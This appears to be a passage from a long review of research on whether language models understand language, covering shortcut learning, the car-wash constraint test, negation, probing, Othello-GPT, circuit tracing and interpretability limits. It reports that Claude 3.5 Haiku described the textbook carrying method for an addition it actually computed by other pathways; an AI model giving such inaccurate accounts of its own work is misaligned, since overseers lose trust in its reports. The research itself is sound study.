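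These figures, the strongest in the paper, come from models that Shaib and colleagues trained on data built to contain the correlation. The sentences were also deliberately vague about how two things were associated, so only the phrasing indicated whether to answer with a country, a continent or something else. A person who had learned from the same sentences would have had to rely on the phrasing too. The experiment shows that models can learn to connect phrasing with a topic, and that greater size does not prevent it, but it does not measure how often they do so when the words of a prompt make the topic clear.

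Shaib and colleagues therefore tested models they had not trained on this data. One task was judging the sentiment of tweets, and another was a version of NLI. The results below are for the synonym variant.

| Model | Tweets | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

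Three of the models did much worse with the second group of patterns, while Llama 4 Maverick's performance hardly changed. But the groups were chosen differently than in the first experiment. Shaib and colleagues could not see which patterns each model had learned with each topic, so they put a pattern in the first group if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and in the second group if it had not. Any model that is sensitive to wording would tend to do better on variants of prompts it had already answered correctly, whether or not it linked grammar with topics.

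Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question. They tested no reasoning models. Zewe overstates the evidence in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an article from MIT's news office, by reporting that even the most powerful models can make this mistake. Shaib and colleagues also found that these kinds of associations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

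### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question about washing a car spread on social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five consistently answered correctly.

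Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that the answer "drive" is ambiguous evidence of understanding. The model may have inferred that the car must be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. These explanations predict different answers only when the car is not needed. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that took the need for the car into account should answer "walk", while one that tends to recommend driving will still answer "drive".

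Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. Both questions in a pair offer the same two actions, but a small edit removes the constraint that made one of them necessary. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. They then asked ten models each question seven times.

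Their measure, paired selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chooses the constrained action (such as driving) when the constraint is active, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is removed. A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always chooses "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it correctly answers every question where the constraint is active.

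Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not:

S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92% and 31%:

S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

The people who judged the questions chose the constrained action in 96.5% of their ratings when it applied and in 9.8% when it did not, so their selectivity was 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867. This probably slightly overestimates human performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. The table gives some of the other results, with S calculated before rounding.

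| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. A test with only the original kind of question would therefore have overstated every model's performance and ranked Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. Some of these extra errors may reflect caution more than misunderstanding, since a person might also drive when they could manage on foot. But the raters did so about half as often as Opus 4.6 and a third as often as GPT-5.4.

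The constraints that models missed were usually of the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of its answers to these questions and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. In one question, the user wants new tyres on their car and the shop is across the street. On average, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time.

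Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026 and did not test GPT-6 Astra. The original question will be a poor test of later models because it has spread widely online and developers may have trained on it. The pairs partly guard against this, since a model that has memorised "drive" will also give that answer about the gift card.

### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues also studied how the constraint and the distance combine to produce an answer. They used seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly, and calculated the score

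s = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive score means the model prefers walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and they expected it to stay about level.

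Instead, the two curves had much the same shape in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Both started high and fell as the distance grew. The need for the car moved the curve down by a roughly constant amount without flattening it. The table shows the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

| Model | Coffee: score at 10 m | Car wash: score at 10 m | Coffee: drives from | Car wash: drives from |
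|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, a score of +8.4 means that "walk" was about 4,400 times as probable as "drive" for coffee 10 metres away. For the car wash, the ratio fell to about 130. The purpose of the trip therefore had a strong effect in the right direction, but "walk" was still far more probable. The model began to recommend driving to the car wash only at 2 kilometres.

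GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" at every distance. Li and colleagues think this is because it started with only a weak preference for walking, which a modest push was enough to change. The paired questions support their explanation, because the model got only 48% of the car-wash-type questions right when the constraint applied. The sloping curve alone is not conclusive, since even a person who knows that the car is essential might be surer about driving when the car wash is 100 kilometres away.

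These scores show what the models would say immediately. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after each question and read the probabilities of the next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. On the paired questions, however, models could reason if that was their default setting.

### Stories about false beliefs

Researchers can also test whether the word statistics of text explain human answers. In a classic psychological test, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket. John should look in the basket if he saw the move, or in the box if he was away. The correct answer depends on what John knows, and both versions of the story mention both places.

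Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places. In 14 of the models (34%), the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character knew. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across all 41 models was 56.4%, not much better than guessing.

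Trott and colleagues then found that the best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another. For every model, the character's knowledge still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's probabilities. People were apparently doing something that these models had not fully learned from text.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place when the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. People often write "thinks" when a belief is doubtful, so a reader could learn to link the word with mistakes. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. Text statistics could therefore be enough to explain this bias, though they could not explain how strongly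 people responded to what John knew.

The largest models in the main comparison had 32 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading proprietary models. Larger models did better on the test, so the gap between models and people may be smaller or absent for the best current models.

### Missing or outweighed

A model can answer wrongly because it did not register the meaning of a prompt, or because it did but an association influenced the answer more. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these causes. They gave six open models pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added. The models preferred the right answer 45% to 58% of the time on the negated prompts and 92% to 97% of the time on the others.

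Zhou and colleagues also checked whether adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction. Suppose "frog" is 100 times as probable as "mammal" without "not" and twice as probable with it. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but "not" has had a large effect. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction for between 95% and 98% of the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues then disabled part of the later layers of each network, so that these layers could no longer bring in information from most of the earlier words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. Some components had apparently been promoting the familiar answer after others had processed the negation. The gains are somewhat inflated because they are the best results across all the layers where the intervention was tried. Many errors also remained, so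 these later components only partly explain the failures.

Yoon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training Gemma 3 12B to respond more strongly to negation. They worked out how "not" already changed the model's probabilities, exaggerated that change, and trained the model to match the result. They trained on questions from only one of their six datasets, but the share of repeated answers on the other five fell from 53% to 15%. The model must already have had much of what it needed to handle negation.

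Yet the same study suggests that something was missing, because the models did worse the more certain they were of the original answer. A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that is not. Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma made the original answer less likely and a default alternative more likely, rather than using the original answer to work out what to exclude. This method fails if the shift is too small or the default is the wrong choice.

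The car-wash results allow a similar objection. All seven models in the distance experiment gave some weight to the need for the car. But the car has to be at the car wash however short the distance is, so a model that weighs this requirement against a short walk has arguably not understood that it is a requirement.

People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The mistake shows that they didn't use everything they knew, but few would conclude from it that they can't understand the question. Most recognise the mistake as soon as someone points it out.

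Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether models recover in a similar way. In the first, they added a clause stating the hidden fact, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. On problems where the constraint applied, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause about the couch's colour had almost no effect. These models could use the fact when it was stated, so many of their errors came from failing to retrieve it.

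General advice to be careful helped much less. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the twelve combinations of model and advice, only one reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. When the researchers asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important thing or place in the question was unavailable, it began to apply constraints that did not exist, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

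## What models' internal states show

Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of a network and learned something about how it handles negation that they could not have learned from its answers alone. Most research on internal states begins by reading them with a probe, which doesn't change the network. Researchers tested probes on grammar early on because linguists had already drawn syntax trees for tens of thousands of sentences, and a probe's output could be checked against those trees.

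### Reading a sentence's grammar

In "The doctor near the actor danced", "actor" is next to "danced", but the doctor did the dancing. A dependency tree shows this by linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Here it links "doctor" to "danced", "near" to "doctor" and "actor" to "near". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "doctor" is one link from "danced" and "actor" is three.

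Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's internal states reflect these distances. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sentence through BERT and record the internal state hᵢ for each word i at one layer. BERT's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. Multiply each state by a matrix B, which can rotate, stretch or flatten the space of states, and measure the squared distance between each pair of words, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².
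3. Adjust B, over many sentences, until these distances come as close as possible to the number of links Δᵢⱼ in the linguists' trees. In symbols, make the sum of |Δᵢⱼ − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²| as small as possible.
4. Take a new sentence, compute all the distances, and join the words into a tree using the shortest links that connect them all.

The best probe recovered 82.5% of the correct links between words from the larger BERT. Linking every word to its neighbour would have recovered 48.9%. Hewitt and Manning also tried an older type of network whose layers for combining words had random, untrained parameters, and recovered 59.8%. BERT had seen no trees in pre-training, so it must have learned much of this structure from predicting words. In a multilingual version of BERT, one probe could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages that researchers tried, according to *Integrating Linguistic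 Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022).

A probe for grammar can also pick up meaning. Someone who sees the words "chef", "cooked" and "soup" can guess how they connect without any grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) removed such clues by testing probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but full of invented words. The share of links between words that one type of probe recovered fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. Most of the probes still beat simple baselines, so grammar accounted for part of their success. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as unclear whether such probes detect abstract grammar or depend on other factors, such as how far apart two words are.

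### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it might succeed by memorising them. It could label "walk" as a verb, for instance, by recognising the word in the internal state and remembering its label from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels, so that every "walk" might be labelled a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can learn these random labels only by memorising which one goes with each word.

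A probe's selectivity is the drop in its accuracy from real to random labels (unrelated to the paired selectivity of the car-wash tests). The table shows three probes that Hewitt and Liang trained on the first layer of ELMo. The linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a state. The others are small networks with an extra layer of units between input and output.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
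|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 units could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise each word's label.

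Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that nobody can tell what the probe relied on. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels measure only the probe's own learning. A random label depends only on the word, and the internal states identify each word, so a probe could score well by using information already in those states. The method in *Probing via Prompting*, which extracts labels through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

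Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it had to answer at once, then trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, and a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone, so the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

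### Information the model does not use

Even when a selective probe finds information in a model's internal states, the model may not use it, as *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) also cautions. One way to test this is to delete the information and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the information in its internal states by removing some of it. In *Amnesic Probing*, they trained a linear probe to identify a property such as part of speech from BERT's final internal states, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing, then had BERT predict words from the altered states. Removing any directions might harm BERT's predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

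BERT normally identified about 94% of words correctly in this test. Its accuracy fell to about 62% when the researchers removed information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, but only to 90% when they removed random directions, so BERT was evidently using parts of speech. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting where phrases begin, well above the 59% from always giving the more common answer, but removing this information left BERT's predictions unchanged. Across the properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether BERT needed the information.

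Deletion is an imperfect test because a linear method can leave behind information that a more complex probe would find, and can remove other information that lies in the same direction. A stronger test replaces one piece of information with another. If a state represents X and the model uses it, changing it to represent Y should produce the specific output that fits Y, which random damage would rarely do.

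### A board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this type used a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello instead of human language. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4" from about 20 million games of random legal play. It learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or a description of the board.

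After training, the model's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained it without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and tested it on those games. It did almost as well, so it had not memorised the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's internal states whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. However, linear probes did badly, so the researchers had to use probes with an extra layer, which Hewitt and Liang had shown can learn a lot by themselves.

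To address this doubt, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal states until the probe classified the disc on a chosen square as the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. Changing a disc also changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the squares it got wrong. Without the intervention, the network made an average of 2.68 errors because it was still predicting for the original boards. With the intervention, it averaged 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average was 0.06, so the network cannot have been recalling a similar game.

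Critics questioned whether the probe had imposed its own format on the network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes worked almost perfectly when the labels were "mine" and "yours", and simple interventions changed the network's predictions.

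A second objection concerns how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) describes neurons that follow many narrow rules, each covering particular squares and recent moves, rather than one procedure that applies anywhere on the board. This is consistent with the interventions, because a network could use a patchwork of rules to compute a board and then use that board to choose a move. But it means that a network can represent the board and still compute it in a clumsy way that might fail on unusual positions.

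Othello also differs greatly from English. The list of moves determines the whole state of the game, and the model had millions of games played on a board with 64 squares, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world. The experiment doesn't answer Bender and Koller's central objection either, because Othello-GPT's states match the structure of a board but nothing connects them to a physical one. It does refute the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which items follow which.

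### Texas, Sacramento and the opposite of small

Researchers at Anthropic applied similar tests to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), using a method called circuit tracing. A single neuron in such a model may respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for some of the network's layers, built from about 30 million "features". Each feature tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Because the substitute is an approximation, they changed the original model to test what the graphs suggested.

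Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" occur together, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph showed both routes. To test the second, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". When they activated features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it changed to "Constantinople". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so an internal state for an intermediate step helped determine the result.

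Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including those for smallness, opposites and largeness, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" in the appropriate language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Statistics about neighbouring words could not easily produce this overlap, because English and Chinese differ so much in word order and vocabulary.

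These results come from individual prompts, many of which the researchers chose because they expected to be able to explain them. The direct route from Dallas to Austin also shows that a model can have both a shortcut and a two-step inference for the same question, as graded accounts of understanding would predict. The correct answer does not show how much each contributed.

### Concepts that a model can report

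The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns newer models and a wider range of concepts. In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way to list the words that an internal state disposes a model to say, either now or later. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens. They nudge an internal state h at some layer and calculate how the nudge would change the network's final states at that position and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix,

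J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a state by J converts it to the format of the final layer, where the model's usual output step can turn it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to identify which words a state makes the model more likely to produce in general, regardless of the current prompt. Each word also gets its own direction in the space of internal states, so the researchers can swap one word for another without changing the rest of a state.

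Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, a lens applied to the model's internal states showed "Soccer", and the model then said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories, using replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

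A different concept vector might have worked just as well, so the researchers also recorded the model's full internal pattern for each concept and split it in two. The part that the lens could express made up only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the replacement among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in only 5%. Some difference was bound to appear because the lens is built from effects on the model's output, so examples where the concept is absent from the output are more informative. When the model had to compute 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, although neither was related to the sentence.

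Another experiment bears on tests that ask models to analyse grammar. The researchers showed the model a passage that led up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens readings. It did appear when they asked for the next word's part of speech. So the model used the grammatical category in both cases, but put it into a form it could report only when the question required it. A person who speaks well but has never heard of adjectives also uses a category they cannot name. This supports Lupyan's complaint that drawing a tree diagram is a poor test of linguistic competence.

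When these reportable states were suppressed, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is a little like the distinction Casto and colleagues draw between shallow processing in the brain's language areas and deeper understanding in other areas, though the experiment doesn't connect the model's words with experience. The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that discards some of the noisiest data and recovers intermediate steps more reliably.

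### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic should be a good place to test whether models generally work by representing a situation and reasoning from it, because a short procedure gives the right answer for any numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3, and did not find one. They tested the models on short problems with two numbers.

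Researchers located the parts of each network that mattered for arithmetic by copying internal states from one problem into another and checking whether the answer changed. The computation that produced the answer was concentrated in a small share of the neurons in the later layers, roughly 1.5% per layer in Llama 3 8B. When the researchers recorded these neurons' activity, they found that most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron might respond when the answer lies within a certain range, another when one of the numbers has a particular remainder after division, and another when the two numbers are equal. Each raised the probability of the answers that fit its pattern.

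Several rules together can give the exact answer even though no single rule does. If some neurons favour answers in the nineties and others favour answers ending in 5, then 95 gets support from both. Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised sums or a general algorithm. In copies of one model saved at different points in training, the heuristics accounted for most of the accuracy from early on, so they did not seem to be left over from a stage that no longer mattered to the model's performance.

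Anthropic's 2025 study found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the answer and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which did not match the pathways they had found.

How far this counts against understanding depends on the rule. Adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, for numbers of any length, and the same features in Claude were active when the model had to add a journal's volume number to its founding year to predict a date. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 is much closer to a shortcut. Both studies looked only at answers given immediately, whereas reasoning models can write out the carrying step by step, which puts at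 least part of the procedure in the text.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict data well also learns the law behind it. They trained a network on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly.

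In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had found this law should need little further training to report the forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it a small amount of such training and then had a program search for the simplest formula that fit the forces it reported. The formulas were nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned separate regularities for separate cases. General-purpose models did not do better when the researchers gave them some of the forces in a prompt and had them predict the rest, although o3 and the others had certainly read about Newton.

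This is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a grasp of the underlying principle, but weaker evidence that the network had no model of its world. Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without knowing about gravity. A network that had learned something like Kepler's ellipses would also have failed to output forces, because it could predict orbits without them.

Vafa and colleagues' results for Othello support the same point. They trained networks further to output the board and found that the boards were often wrong, but the legal next moves on them were exactly right. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing two boards on which the same moves are legal, and the networks tended to confuse such boards. In the original Othello-GPT, by contrast, probes had recovered nearly every square. A probe shows what someone can extract from the internal states with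 enough labelled data, while a little further training shows which distinctions the network tends to use when it learns a new task.

### Who did what to whom

A comparison with human brains points to another possible gap. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people while they read 108 short sentences, divided into six sets of sentences that shared most of their words. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" contains the same words as "The director brought the equipment to the cameraman", so a measure based on vocabulary rates the two as nearly identical, even though the cameraman and the director have swapped roles.

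For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues calculated how similar the readers' brain activity was. They also calculated how similar the sentences were in several computer representations, then correlated the two measures, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 none. Some of the representations came from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and consisted of one list of numbers per sentence. The graph and hybrid representations explicitly mark who did what. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the results for sentence pairs within the same set.

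| Representation | Agreement with brain activity | Agreement with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average of five transformer models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid of word meanings and roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers did better than the representation that ignored word order, but they treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than brains or people did. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the sentence the way the brain does. The journal eLife, which published a revised version in May 2026, called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

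The brain correlations are all small, however, and people's own ratings of the sentences had a correlation with brain activity close to zero, so a mismatch between a model and brain activity is hard to interpret. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any of the representations did. The hybrid that correlated best with brain activity also used GPT-4 to work out who did what. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results do not show that models fail to represent roles.

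Information about who did what to whom may be stored outside a model's overall representation of a sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how four language models represent sentences with the same or reversed roles. The overall similarity of the models' internal states depended mostly on grammatical form and hardly at all on the roles. But some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked the roles reliably. So the models could extract the roles, but the roles affected their overall representations much less than they affect people's. BERT's failure on the HANS items that swapped subject and object would fit the same pattern.

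### How much of a model anyone can explain

These findings describe parts of models. The Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that circuit tracing, which took hours of work per prompt, gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they wrote, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its goal of "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by splitting them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reported in December 2026 that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favoured work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The change was partly a matter of urgency, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing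 out its reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less about how it reached an answer. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Descriptions that leave out too much make the reconstruction worse, so the training favours informative ones. However, it does not directly reward accuracy, and Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

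Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in Qwen3-32B have one main function and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained, though he presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Even if researchers could interpret every neuron, they would still have to work out how millions of them combine to answer a particular question.

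Finding an internal state for Texas that drives an answer is enough to show that the model represents Texas in that case. But showing that a model uses only shortcuts, or never uses them, would require a complete account of its internal workings, which nobody has.

### Which senses of understanding the evidence bears on

The interventions give good evidence that internal states drive the output, which is one half of representational understanding. Exchanging "Texas" for "California" or flipping a disc produced the specific answer that fit the new content, in models trained to predict sequences. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such models contain only associations between words. The evidence covers particular contents on particular tasks, and the studies of arithmetic and orbits show that a model can give right answers on other tasks without the expected representation.

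The other half, that these states stand for what the words are about, is harder to establish. A critic can say that the state for Texas, like the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, concerns the word rather than the place. This is less plausible because the model uses the same features in English, French and Chinese, but those features could stand either for things or only for relations that the three languages share.

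Evidence from a model's internal states can explain why the model failed a test of responsive understanding, and so suggest whether a little more training might fix the failure, as it did for negation. This evidence cannot replace such tests, because a model may represent a constraint and still give an answer that violates it.

The evidence shows almost nothing about whether models have human-like understanding. The researchers who compare Claude's reportable states with conscious access in people take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The brain study found that five transformers organise sentences differently from human readers. That counts against the claim that the models process language as people do, but it doesn't show whether they have experiences.

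## How far test results can be trusted on new inputs

Most people who rely on a language model can't examine its internal states, so they look at how it did on a test and infer that it will do about as well on similar cases. Suppose a housing office wants a model to flag tenants' letters that report a need for urgent repairs. Staff try it on 200 old letters, and it agrees with their decisions on 190 of them. They conclude that it will be right about 95% of the time on future letters.

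### From the test to the next case

Part of this inference is ordinary statistics. If the 200 letters are a random sample of the letters the office will go on receiving, the score has a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

and the model's true accuracy is probably between 92% and 98%. This holds however the model gets its answers. A model that simply flags letters containing words like "leak" would keep its 95% for as long as the same mix of letters arrived. It would start to fail if many tenants wrote to thank the office for mending leaks.

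People usually want a test to show how well someone will do outside it. Patients expect a doctor who passed a written exam to treat them competently in a clinic, where nobody provides a list of options. That expectation is justified only if the exam and the clinic require the same ability, and for language models they may not. In a study that the hospital group Mass General Brigham announced in 2026, Rao and colleagues had 21 models act as the doctor in a series of cases. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. But the models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test for.

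Tests from psychology can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 matched people on stories about false beliefs and beat them on tests of irony, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, but models of this kind sometimes failed on altered versions of the stories. For example, they were worse at inferring that someone can see what is inside a transparent bag.

### Potemkin understanding

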